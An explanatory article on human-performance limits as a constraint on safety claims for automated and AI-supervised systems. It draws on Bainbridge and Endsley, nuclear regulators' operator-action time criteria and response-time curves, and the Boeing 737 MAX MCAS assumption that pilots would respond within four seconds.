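# Limits of human performance as a design constraint for AI-supervised operations

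## What an operator limit is and why a safety claim depends on it

An operator limit is a bound on what a person can reliably do while running or watching a machine, such as how fast they respond to a single fault, how much work they get through in an hour, or how long they can keep looking for something that rarely happens. These limits matter because many automated systems have a person as their last protection. They rely on a pilot to notice that the autopilot is acting on a faulty sensor, a driver to take the wheel, or an employee to read the command that a software agent is about to run and block it if it looks dangerous. A claim that such a system is safe therefore depends on a prediction about human performance, which may be false.

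An *AI-supervised operation* is one that an AI or other automated system runs or watches, while a person oversees that system or takes over from it. The *operator* is the person whose detection, decision or action the safety of the operation relies on: a pilot, an air traffic controller, a driver, a remote worker, or a reviewer of an AI agent's output. The definition includes aircraft and chemical plants that contain no AI, because most measurements of operator limits come from such places and because the limits belong to the person, who brings the same memory and attention to an AI system as to a control panel from the 1970s. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, argued in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that a new mechanism for producing automated behaviour does not relieve problems that arise from changing the person's role. Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg similarly argued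 that many of the "new" problems are not so new, at a 2025 seminar on human oversight whose proceedings Langer, Dachselt and colleagues published as *Challenges of Human Oversight* (2025).

The inference has a boundary, though. What carries over is the mechanism and not the number: seconds measured in a cockpit do not tell us how long a programmer needs to spot a bad command. And AI changes some of the work. Endsley observed that systems built by machine learning are opaque even to their developers, and that they may alter with each update, so that an operator's understanding of them goes out of date. Both should make a fault harder to diagnose, in which case figures from older automation may flatter the newer kind. (Her further claim that AI "is still not that intelligent" leaned on the chatbots of early 2023 and has aged badly. The argument about people does not need it.)

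The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional association of human factors specialists, states as a design rule in *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* (2023) that systems that employ AI "should not require the human operator to perform beyond human performance limits". It adds that developers of safety-critical systems should demonstrate, with representative users, that operators can detect the AI's deficiencies and take control within the time available, even when they are inattentive or busy with something else. In *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), the society urged the US Congress to prohibit AI in defence, aviation, healthcare and other critical applications unless it passes tests of this sort. Neither policy statement gives figures for the limits. The figures depend on the task, and finding them requires breaking the task into its parts.

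### One response and the time it needs

To prevent an accident, an operator must *detect* that something is wrong, *diagnose* what it is, *decide* what to do, and *act*. An operator who fails at any one of these steps does not prevent the accident. Suppose a cooling pump fails in a chemical plant. The operator has to notice the rising temperature or hear the alarm, work out that the pump and not the thermometer is at fault, choose between starting the spare pump and shutting the reactor down, and then find the right control and use it.

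*Time available* runs from the first usable sign of a problem until action can no longer prevent harm. *Time required* is the time people take to detect, diagnose, decide and act. The *time margin* is time available minus time required. If it is negative, even a skilful response comes too late.

Designers can easily overestimate the time available and underestimate the time required. The time available starts at the first usable sign of a problem, and automation can delay that sign. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), to which much of this field goes back, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller compensates for a developing fault and so hides it until the trend is beyond control. The time required includes gaining *situation awareness*, an understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next, as well as acting on it. Bainbridge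 noted that operators who ran a process by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency doesn't have that time. For drivers of automated cars, a review cited in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) put the time to recover from a secondary task at roughly 27 seconds.

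A single figure like that can mislead, because the time required varies between people, and for the same person between a good afternoon and four in the morning. It is therefore a distribution. If the median operator takes 27 seconds and the designer allows 27 seconds, half of all responses will be late. Allowing twice the median may still be too little. Suppose the median time required is 30 seconds, one response in twenty takes longer than 90, and the times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. If the system allows 60 seconds, about 15% of responses are still late. To reduce that to 1%, the designer must allow about 142 seconds, nearly five times the median. Nuclear analysts plot this relation between time and success as a time-reliability curve. These percentages don't include responses that are on time but wrong.

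### A stream of requests, and a screen on which nothing happens

One of the three limits is the speed of a single response. Another is the rate at which a person can work when requests keep coming. *Workload* is the demand a task places on a person relative to that person's capacity. *Utilisation* is the share of an operator's working time spent on tasks that demand attention. It is a cruder measure than workload but easier to compute.

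Consider an invented remote operator who answers requests from a fleet of machines, each request taking exactly one minute.

| Requests per hour | Minutes of work per hour | Utilisation | What happens to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 67% | The operator keeps up over the hour |
| 70 | 70 | 117% | The backlog grows by ten requests an hour |

An operator who needs one minute per request cannot keep up with 70 an hour, however hard they try. After three hours, 30 requests are waiting, and a new one waits half an hour before anyone looks at it. Delays become a problem well below 100% utilisation, because requests arrive at irregular intervals. If they arrive at random, the standard queueing formula for jobs of fixed length gives an average wait of one minute at 40 requests an hour. At 54 an hour, where utilisation is 90% and the operator is idle for an average of six minutes an hour,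 the average wait is four and a half minutes. That wait uses up the time available to respond, so an operator who could deal with any single request promptly is then poor protection against a problem that needs an answer within two minutes.

Sustained attention is a different sort of limit because it applies when an operator has almost nothing to do. Drawing on vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. This decline in detecting rare signals as monitoring continues is called the *vigilance decrement*. Utilisation does not measure it, so an operator who has to act on a display only once a month appears to have enormous spare capacity.

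The three limits should be considered separately because they have different remedies. Adding a second operator halves the number of requests each person handles, but it does not help either of them diagnose a fault faster, and it may not reduce boredom.

Operators perform worse when they have either too much or too little to do. Overloaded operators queue tasks, rush them or drop them, while the attention of underloaded operators wanders and they have no current picture of the system to reason from. PIARC's *Automation and Human Factors*, guidance from the World Road Association, therefore advises designers to use automation to prevent overload, but not so much that the user gets bored. In experiments that Bainbridge reviewed, Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop (one variable that the operator holds at its target) better by hand, but did better with an autopilot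 in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. In another study by Ephrath, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. An aid can evidently add to workload, so a designer cannot know that a new one relieves the operator without measuring its effect.

### The argument against the safety claim

A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough to run. A *credited action* is a human action that the analysis counts as reducing risk. The objection to relying on operators beyond their limits then goes as follows:

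1. The safety case counts on a human action to reduce the risk.
2. In the conditions that call for it, the action needs more than people can reliably give.
3. Nothing else in the system supplies the same reduction.
4. Therefore the claimed reduction in risk does not exist.

The accident rate is the rate of dangerous failures multiplied by the chance that the operator fails to rescue the situation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the automation fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the safety case depends on operators rescuing 99 of every 100 failures. That would mean one accident in 100,000 hours. But if the median time operators need equals the time available, they rescue at most 50 of every 100, and there is at least one accident in 2,000 hours, fifty times the claimed rate. Operators still prevent some accidents, but the system was acceptable only because they were supposed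 to reduce the rate a hundredfold.

A manufacturer might say that it doesn't rely on the operator, who is only an extra layer of protection. That is true if the system still meets its safety target when the operator is left out of the calculation. Otherwise, the safety claim depends on the operator. The manufacturer would have a better argument if the system had a *safe fallback*, a state it can reach without human help, such as a controlled stop. A fallback that works in the situation at hand reduces the risk without relying on the operator, which is why HFES asks for one wherever an AI system could do harm. But some systems, such as aircraft in flight, cannot stop.

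That leaves the claim that people cannot reliably do what the safety case asks, and this is a matter of fact about each task. General talk of "human oversight" tends to hide it. Langer and colleagues define human oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks in order to mitigate risks sufficiently, and they make its effectiveness depend on the overseer's access to the relevant knowledge, power to change the outcome, self-control and fitting intentions. Now picture a reviewer with a complete log and a stop button. On paper this person has both knowledge and power. If the log takes ten minutes to read and the harm arrives in one, they have neither at the moment that counts. (Who should answer for the result, in law or in morals, is a separate question.)

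### Why automation pushes people towards their limits

Bainbridge gave reasons to expect such safety cases often, even from careful engineers. A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These leftover tasks do not make a sensible job for a person, and they include the hardest task, which is to take over when the automation meets a situation it cannot handle.

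The same change also takes away the practice operators need for the tasks left to them. Studies of process operators show that experienced ones move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while novices make it oscillate around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. Operators take over when something has gone wrong, which is when, as Bainbridge put it, they need to be more skilled and less loaded than average.

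Having a person monitor the computer does not remove the difficulty. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the designer brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, that judgement may not be good enough to assess the results either. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor has "an impossible task". This is a little too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. A person who could not plan the best routes for a hundred lorries can still see that one of them runs through a lake. The argument holds where checking takes the same judgement as deciding, which is fairly common.

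Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and occasional anecdotes, such as one about an automated plant where the operators switched to manual at night unless a manager was present. She ran no experiment for the paper, and its reputation rests on how well later events have fitted it. Barry Strauch, a retired accident investigator, reviewed those events in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) and found the problems she described still turning up in accidents. He also drew attention to an earlier experiment by Wickens and Kessel that bears directly on her central claim. In it, people who were controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people who were monitoring an automatic controller.

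Endsley's work explains that result through situation awareness. People who monitor automation drop "out of the loop" because their displays may show them too little, they grow complacent, and they passively take in information they would otherwise have to work out. In a 2018 talk, *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Endsley described such operators as slow to detect a problem and then slow to regain an understanding of what the system is doing. They also can't be relied on to notice that they have lost awareness and pay more attention. Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between people's actual and perceived situation awareness.

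Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) combines several decades of research into a model of human-autonomy system oversight. Its central proposition, the *automation conundrum*, is that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. This happens because people reasonably learn to direct their attention elsewhere when automation is reliable. Endsley restated the conundrum in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, citing, among other work, a 2019 study by Gawron that found 26 accidents among major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand or manage the automation. This count shows that the failure happens but not how often, because it leaves out the occasions when pilots intervened successfully.

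Despite the conundrum, better automation can make a system safer. Suppose the automation improves so that it fails a tenth as often, but operators become less attentive as a result and miss twice the share of failures. Accidents still fall by a factor of five. However, a designer who combines the new failure rate with the old rescue rate will overstate the system's safety, because the old rescue rate came from operators who still had reason to pay attention.

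### Whether training removes the limit

Better training is a partial answer to these limits. Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on control or, failing that, simulator practice, and thought that thoroughly drilled responses could "buy time" in failures that are not too fast. HFES wants every operator of an AI system to be trained, and retrained each time the software changes.

Training shifts the distribution of the time operators need. In the invented case above, where 15% of responses missed a 60-second deadline, suppose practice cuts the median response time from 30 seconds to 20 without changing the relative spread. The share of late responses then falls to 5%. This threefold improvement is well worth the expense, but one response in twenty is still late, and if the next version of the machine allows only 20 seconds, half will be. Training has a similar effect on the rate of work. If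 the operator facing seventy requests an hour learns to answer each in 50 seconds instead of 60, utilisation drops from 117% to 97%. The backlog no longer grows without end, but with random arrivals the average wait settles at nearly fifteen minutes.

Training helps less with sustained attention, because the decline Bainbridge described affects people who are already trying hard. It is also difficult to train for unforeseen faults, because an instructor cannot simulate a fault that nobody knows about. Operators can learn general strategies for unfamiliar situations, but these require thought, so they are slower than a drilled response that someone worked out in advance. Operators also get the least practice with the automation that needs their intervention least often, so they may need the most expensive training for it.

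Bainbridge therefore sorted failures by their speed. If the process can safely continue for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual shutdown is a reasonable plan. If failures are somewhat faster, a highly practised operator may manage, with automation taking the actions the operator has no time for. For failures that happen within a few seconds and without warning, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever the investment needed. If engineers cannot provide one, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

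## When nuclear plants may rely on an operator's action

Nuclear regulators apply a rule similar to Bainbridge's advice to automate the response to very fast failures, and they define "fast" numerically. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and the fuel can melt if that heat isn't removed. Plants therefore have safety systems that stop the reaction, inject water and remove heat. For each system, the designer has to choose whether it starts automatically or someone in the control room starts it. If the designer chooses the person, the safety case counts that person's action as a credited action, and the regulator has to decide whether the plant can rely on that person to act.

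### The 30-minute rule

In Britain that regulator is the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), whose inspectors use its guide *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). Under this guide, safety systems should start automatically, with no need for human action, in any fast-acting fault, typically one that needs a response in less than 30 minutes. The automatic system must also have enough capacity to keep working without an operator's help. A cooling tank that opens by itself but runs dry after ten minutes fails this requirement if an operator has to refill it. Operators may start a safety system early if they see the need, but the design should stop them from switching off one that is working correctly while the plant still needs it.

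ONR's 30 minutes begin when the control room receives an indication that the plant needs a safety system. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) has a similar rule for reactors but counts from the event that caused the problem. The two moments are often close together, but if the control room receives no indication of a leak for the first eight minutes, WENRA's period ends 30 minutes after the leak began and ONR's ends after 38. ONR's method better protects the operator's time to think, since nobody can diagnose a fault before there is a sign of it. ONR's period does not restart each time the situation develops, though the plant's owner must still show that there is time for the later tasks.

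To apply the rule, engineers first work out the latest time at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe condition. Human-factors analysts then estimate how long operators need to detect the fault, diagnose it and plan a response. The safety case may assume that operators begin to act at 30 minutes or when they are ready, whichever is later. They must finish before the safety system's latest start time.

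Suppose, with invented figures, that operators need 12 minutes to diagnose a fault and 15 minutes to start a pump, and that the pump must be running 50 minutes after the alarm. They would probably finish at minute 27, but the safety case has to assume that they begin work on the pump at minute 30 and finish at minute 45, five minutes before the deadline. If the pump had to be running by minute 40, the action would fail the test, even though a typical crew would finish 13 minutes early. The designer would then normally have to automate the pump or give the plant more time, for instance with a bigger tank.

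The 30-minute rule is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and face many alarms without yet understanding the situation. Its purpose is to make machines cover that period. ONR states that the figure is not based on a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would vary by event and plant. The rule is therefore not evidence that operators are dependable after 30 minutes.

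The owner of an existing plant that cannot meet the rule may still credit an earlier action by showing that automation is not reasonably practicable and that operators have enough time, with a margin for uncertainty. Owners of simpler facilities, where few things can go wrong, may argue that the rule has little value there. The rule also does not apply to probabilistic safety analysis, which uses best estimates of timing, or to severe accidents beyond those the plant was designed for. ONR still wants inspectors to treat early actions in severe accidents with considerable caution, because operators know such events only from exercises and limited simulations.

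ONR gives a crane driver as an example of someone who may need less than 30 minutes. The driver is already controlling the load, can recognise the few possible faults, and always responds by stopping the crane, so there is little to diagnose. Few of these conditions hold for someone who has spent the past three hours watching an automatic system work perfectly.

Work outside the control room needs more time. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 60 minutes as a possible minimum for such actions, compared with 30 minutes for actions inside it. ONR has not adopted the 60-minute figure. For an action that the control room directs, it expects at least 30 minutes for detection and diagnosis, plus time for communication, travel and the work itself, which can add up to more than an hour.

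### The American search for a time criterion

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took up the question in 1978 as a "generic issue", a safety problem common to many plants. NRC's *Item B-17* explains that existing designs relied on operators to respond to certain disturbances. For example, after a pipe break, the operators of some pressurised-water reactors had to switch the emergency cooling from a storage tank to recirculated water before the tank ran out, and they had less time if the break was bigger.

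In March 1982 the NRC estimated the costs and benefits of automating some of these actions. It assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls fail once in 10,000. On these and other assumptions, automation would cost $72 million and spare the public 7,800 man-rem of radiation (one man-rem is a dose of one rem to one person), or roughly $9,200 per man-rem. On that basis, the NRC gave the issue a medium priority. The calculation depended on assumed failure rates, and the NRC acknowledged that a more detailed analysis might change the result by a factor of ten to a hundred in either direction.

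A staff memorandum of March 2000 proposed to resolve the issue with no new requirements, and that was still its status when the NRC last reviewed the entry in March 2026. The staff reasoned that other changes had dealt with the concern: better training, plant-specific simulators, a risk study of every operating plant, and symptom-based procedures. These procedures let operators respond to a symptom, such as falling water level, without first identifying its cause.

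A time criterion did emerge, but as a draft industry standard known as ANSI-N660. It gave designers two tests. The first set a minimum interval after the alarm during which only automatic systems could take the required safety actions. The interval was longer for rarer and more severe accidents, on the theory that these cause more stress and that operators know the procedures less well. The second test allowed the operator at least 45 seconds for each manipulation of a control, so designers had to allow at least three minutes for four switches. If the action was needed sooner, the designer had to automate it.

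The American Nuclear Society published the standard as ANSI/ANS-58.8 in 1984, revised it in 1994 and 2019, and reaffirmed the latest edition in 2024. The 1994 edition, "Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions", still used fixed minimum intervals but recognised that operators should in practice be able to respond correctly in less time. The 2019 edition has a broader title, "Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants", which no longer limits the subject to design or safety-related actions.

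### What crews did in simulators

The NRC paid Oak Ridge National Laboratory to find out whether the draft's intervals matched what operators do. Data from real emergencies were too scarce, so the researchers used training simulators, which reproduce a control room and calculate how the plant would respond. *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) reports ten exercises for a boiling-water reactor, performed by 24 groups of operators from three utilities. Each exercise simulated an abnormal event or emergency, and the simulator's computer recorded what the operators did and when.

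Response times generally fell within the intervals that the draft allowed, but they were not systematically related to the severity of the event, which was the draft's whole basis for giving operators more time in some accidents than in others. Groups with more experience were slightly faster. On limited data, operators also omitted more than 5% of the actions they should have taken. The draft standard did not address such errors, since its tests concern only the time needed to act correctly.

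Beare and colleagues also doubted the draft's assumption that operators recover from the shock, diagnose the event, find the procedure and then act. Earlier interviews with licensed operators had suggested that they often respond to symptoms before they have fully diagnosed the event, and use the plant's reaction to work out what is wrong. Operators also memorise some immediate actions and carry them out before opening the procedure. Where this happens, a standard that forbids any credit for action during a fixed "thinking" period makes a cautious allowance for time but misrepresents how operators behave.

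The programme also ran two series of exercises for pressurised-water reactors, one before and one after the boiling-water study, and compared simulator results with records of real events. In the programme's final report, *Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1984), Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues concluded that time alone is an unsatisfactory measure of whether a task is suitable for an operator. Too little time may guarantee failure, they argued, but "sufficient time alone will not guarantee reliable operation". They proposed a computer model that simulates detection, thought, action and recovery from errors, and produces a probability distribution for the time to complete the task correctly. Its predictions agreed in general with field data on one event, the failure of a relief valve, but the researchers wanted more extensive tests.

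### Fire, and the difference between feasible and reliable

Fire can make an operator's job harder still, because someone may have to leave the control room and work a valve or circuit breaker by hand. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged cables for both sets of shutdown equipment, which were supposed to back each other up. The NRC then required plants to separate such equipment with fire barriers, or with a combination of distance, detectors and automatic suppression. Inspectors later found that some plants lacked the required protection and were relying on people instead, for example to go and open a valve that a fire had closed.

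The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) helps NRC staff decide when to accept an operator's action as a substitute. An action is *feasible* if a crew can complete it in the time available. It is *reliable* if different crews can do so dependably under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable, so a safety case should not depend on it.

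The analysis follows a timeline:

1. The clock starts at the first indication of a fire.
2. The control-room crew confirms the fire and finds out where it is.
3. The crew gets out the fire procedure, calls the fire brigade and briefs the person who will act.
4. That person collects tools and protective equipment, walks to the location, does the work and confirms that it had the intended effect.
5. The analyst adds a margin for whatever the measured time leaves out.
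6. The total must be no longer than the time available before the fire's consequences make it impossible to keep the reactor safely shut down.

Some actions are preventive, such as cutting the power to a valve before a fire can make it move. Others respond to damage that has already happened, and for these the analyst has to assume that the damage occurs at the moment that leaves the crew the least time.

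The plant measures the second, third and fourth steps in a demonstration by at least one established crew, selected at random. It should not limit the choice to the most recently trained crews, lay out the tools beforehand or loosen a valve wheel that is usually stiff. If operators would need breathing apparatus in a fire, they should preferably wear it in the demonstration. The demonstration uses the minimum number of staff and includes control room activity. Without these precautions, it could easily measure only how fast a prepared crew works on a quiet day.

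Even a careful demonstration cannot expose operators to toxic smoke, and it may have to leave out turning certain valves because the reactor is running. The margin therefore has to cover smoke, heat, noise, water on the floor, locked doors, faulty radios and a fire that blocks the shortest route. It also has to cover differences in people's strength, memory and reaction to fire, and in how well crews work together. Where smoke could seriously reduce visibility, no margin is enough, and the NRC advises that plants should generally not rely on the action.

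In 2004 the NRC asked six experts in areas such as plant operation, inspection, fire risk and human factors how large the margin should be. They worked through invented scenarios. In one, two operators reconfigured a cooling system during a fire. The assumed demonstration time was 24 minutes, and the experts estimated that the work would take 28 to 46 minutes in a real fire. In a harder version, the fire had already closed three valves. The demonstration time was then 32 minutes, and the estimates ranged from 43 to 60. The panel concluded that the time available should be at least double the demonstrated time.

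The experts had very little data. A search had found no measurements they could apply directly. The NRC considered the data behind ANSI/ANS-58.8 too limited and too general for fires, and thought the standard itself was probably too conservative for most of these actions. In one example, starting and controlling an emergency injection system was estimated to take 30 minutes but took nearly 90 in a fairly realistic demonstration. The example shows that estimates made at a desk can be far too low, but it is weaker evidence of how much longer an action would take in a real fire than in a good demonstration.

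The factor of two never became a requirement. The NRC abandoned the rule for which it had convened the panel, and the industry objected to a single margin. The 2007 guide includes the panel's work as an illustration and lets plants justify the extra time in their own way. In its replies to comments on the draft guide, the NRC said that the less a demonstration resembles a real fire, the more time the plant has to add.

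A group of reactor owners complained that the NRC was adding theoretical requirements to an analysis that already assumed an unusually bad fire, and that the reduction in risk did not justify the effort. Their objection had merit, because worst-case assumptions compound and can rule out an action that would nearly always work. But these plants were asking to rely on an operator's action instead of a wall. The NRC answered that people are typically less reliable than passive barriers and that the uncertainties are real, so it needed evidence before it could accept the substitution.

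### From a deadline to a probability

A risk analyst cannot use a pass or fail test to estimate how often operators will be late. *Human reliability analysis* is meant to estimate the probability that people will fail at a task. One of its best-known methods, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, breaks a task into steps and combines the probabilities of success at each. Kozinsky and colleagues pointed out that this technique focuses on visible actions, such as moving a switch, and does not estimate how long the task takes.

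Time-reliability curves fill that gap. A widely used version is HCR/ORE, short for Human Cognitive Reliability/Operator Reliability Experiments, which the Electric Power Research Institute in the United States developed with data from simulator crews. Its formula is

P(no response in time) = 1 − Φ(ln(T/T½)/σ)

Here T is the time left for operators to detect the problem, diagnose it and decide what to do, and T½ is the median time crews need to do this. ln is the natural logarithm, and σ measures the spread of the logarithms of the crews' times. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which gives the share of the distribution below a given value. The formula assumes that response times are lognormal.

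In an invented example, a fault damages the plant after 60 minutes. The first alarm sounds after 10 minutes, and the manual work takes another 10, so T is 40 minutes. If T½ is 15 minutes and σ is 0.6, about two-thirds of crews take between 8 and 27 minutes to decide. Then ln(40/15) is 0.98, and dividing by 0.6 gives 1.63. About 5% of the bell curve lies above that value, so the crew has about a 5% chance of failing to respond in time, even though it has more than two and a half times as long as the median crew needs. If T is only 20 minutes, the probability rises to about 32%.

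The result depends heavily on the spread, as the table shows for the same median of 15 minutes.

| Time for detection, diagnosis and decision (T) | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.6 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 24% | 32% | 37% |
| 40 minutes | 0.7% | 5% | 14% |
| 60 minutes | 0.03% | 1% | 6% |

When σ is 0.6, this crew would need about an hour of thinking time to reach the failure rate of one in 100 that the NRC assumed for operators in its 1982 estimate. Delays in the physical work leave less time to think. If the manual work takes 20 minutes instead of 10, T falls to 30 minutes and the probability of a late response rises from 5% to 12%.

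The same formula gives a rough check on the factor of two. Suppose that times for the whole action, from alarm to completed work, are lognormal, and that the demonstrated time is the median. Allowing twice that time keeps late responses to 1% only if σ is 0.3 or less. If σ is 0.6, 12% are late. The demonstrated time may not be the median, however, because one crew is a small sample and may be a fast one. If one random crew sets the time and another responds to the fire, the second takes more than twice as long as the first in about 5% of cases when σ is 0.3, and in about 21% when it is 0.6. If the demonstration includes bad conditions, fewer responses will be late, because the demonstrated time will be longer.

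### How far to trust the curve

Much of an estimated 5% failure probability is extrapolation, because it depends on the slow tail of the curve, where researchers have few observations. Even if all 24 groups in a study like that of Beare and colleagues had met some deadline, the result would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 12%. To claim a rate of 1% or less, an analyst has to assume that the lognormal shape holds beyond the range of the data.

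Response times measured in a simulator may also differ from those in a real emergency. Crews in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong. A crew on an ordinary night shift doesn't expect trouble, and may spend the first few minutes assuming that an instrument is faulty. If this raises the median in the example from 15 minutes to 20, the probability of a late response rises from 5% to 12%. Crews could sometimes respond faster in a real emergency, since it may focus their attention more than an exercise does. The Oak Ridge programme was right to compare simulator times with real events, but real events are rare, especially the most serious ones.

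The most serious objection to the formula is that it treats every failure as a failure to act in time. A crew that misreads a gauge may reach the wrong diagnosis in five minutes and hold to it for the next fifty, and a longer deadline helps them only if something makes them look again. The Electric Power Research Institute recognised this and offered a companion method that examines causes such as misleading displays or ambiguous procedures. ONR likewise reminds its inspectors that available time is never the only influence on performance and may not be the main one, because the design of the controls, the procedures and the training also matter.

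The time calculation is therefore much more useful for rejecting an action than for approving one. If the median crew needs 15 minutes and the plant allows 10, improving the display's colour scheme is unlikely to make the action acceptable. If the plant allows 60, the analyst has shown only that the crew is unlikely to be late, and must still assess whether it will act correctly.

### Small crews, remote control and AI

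The number of people on shift determines which actions a plant can credit. Under the NRC's fire guide, someone carrying out a manual action should not also be fighting the fire or running the control room at the time, and every shift needs enough trained people for whatever actions a fire may require. Suppose the manual work in the 60-minute example consists of two ten-minute jobs in the same room. Two people can do them at once, but one person needs 20 minutes, which cuts the thinking time to 30 minutes and more than doubles the chance of a late response. An owner who reduces the crew therefore changes the safety case, even if the reactor and its alarms stay the same.

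Designers of new reactors hope to avoid the problem by leaving operators with nothing urgent to do. US regulations traditionally prescribe a minimum crew, which is four licensed operators for a single operating reactor. Part 53, a licensing framework for advanced reactors that the NRC proposed in October 2024, would let an applicant justify a different number by analysing the work. It would also allow a lighter form of operator licensing at plants that can limit the consequences of an accident without any human action. If a plant can in fact do this, its crew can shrink because the safety case no longer relies on the crew's actions. Cutting the crew first and then looking for arguments to justify it does not make a plant safer.

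Remote operation also requires a working communication link. Under the fire guide, plants are already expected to show that a fire will not disable the radios or telephones that an action depends on, and to include communication in the demonstration. A remote operator needs the link both to receive the alarm and to respond, so a fault that cuts it can prevent both. If someone has to travel to the site to operate a valve, the time required should include the journey.

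ONR's guide, which is not due for review until November 2029, has no separate provision for AI, but its logic can be applied to AI systems. If an AI system read the alarms and suggested a diagnosis, so that operators were ready to act after 3 minutes instead of 12, they would have more spare time, but the safety case for a new reactor would still have to assume that they begin at minute 30. An AI system that started the pump by itself would remove the operator from the early response, but it would be doing the work of an automatic safety system, and its owner would have to prove that it is as dependable as one.

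## The four-second assumption behind the Boeing 737 MAX

The 30-minute rule gives nuclear operators time to think, which pilots often don't have. When Boeing assessed a new flight-control function on its 737 MAX airliner, it assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and counter it within about four seconds. The function later acted on false sensor readings in two aircraft, and both crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019.

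### What MCAS did

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a small piece of conventional software. The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing's tests showed that these engines tended to push the nose up at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. To counter this tendency, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots use the same stabiliser to *trim* the aircraft, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

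The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both accident investigations. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS worked:

1. MCAS became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and a sensor reported an angle of attack above a threshold.
2. It moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with trim switches on their control wheels.
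4. If they did so and the sensor still reported a high angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser again after five seconds.

To break the cycle, the pilots had to use two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim, and then trim the aircraft by hand.

Boeing gave MCAS more power late in development. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft was certified, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one during each flight. Boeing had been more cautious with the KC-46 military tanker, whose version of MCAS uses at least two sensors, moves the stabiliser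 once per activation, and switches off when the pilot pulls back on the stick.

The higher limit meant that a pilot who responded slowly could have more movement to undo. The first automatic movement on Lion Air 610 lasted ten seconds. If it covered the full 2.5 degrees at a constant rate, a pilot who intervened after four seconds would have had to undo one degree, and a pilot who intervened after ten would have had to undo all 2.5. Under the old limit, neither would have had to undo more than 0.6 degrees.

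### How the assumption reduced the safeguards

Before certification, engineers carry out a *functional hazard assessment*, in which they list the ways a function can fail and grade each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The grade determines how much protection the design needs. By the usual convention for airliners, a major failure should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in ten million, and a catastrophic one once in a billion. The design must also ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure.

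A failure's severity grade often depends on how the pilots respond. An unwanted nose-down movement can be fatal unless they reverse it promptly. Boeing graded unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major", even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots would readily notice the turning trim wheel, the changing flight path or the heavier control column, and could return to level flight with the column alone or by trimming. If the movement continued, Boeing said, they would recognise a known failure called "runaway stabiliser" and follow the procedure for it. Boeing had pilots repeat the simulator assessment after the 2016 redesign, and kept the grade.

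The House committee pointed out that Boeing's assessment did not rate the failure as severe enough to require a second sensor. That rating relied on the assumed pilot response, which became the main protection against a faulty sensor because there was no second one. In November 2018, a Boeing official defended the design to the American Airlines pilots' union. He rejected the charge that a single fault could defeat MCAS, saying that the "function and trained pilot are part of the system".

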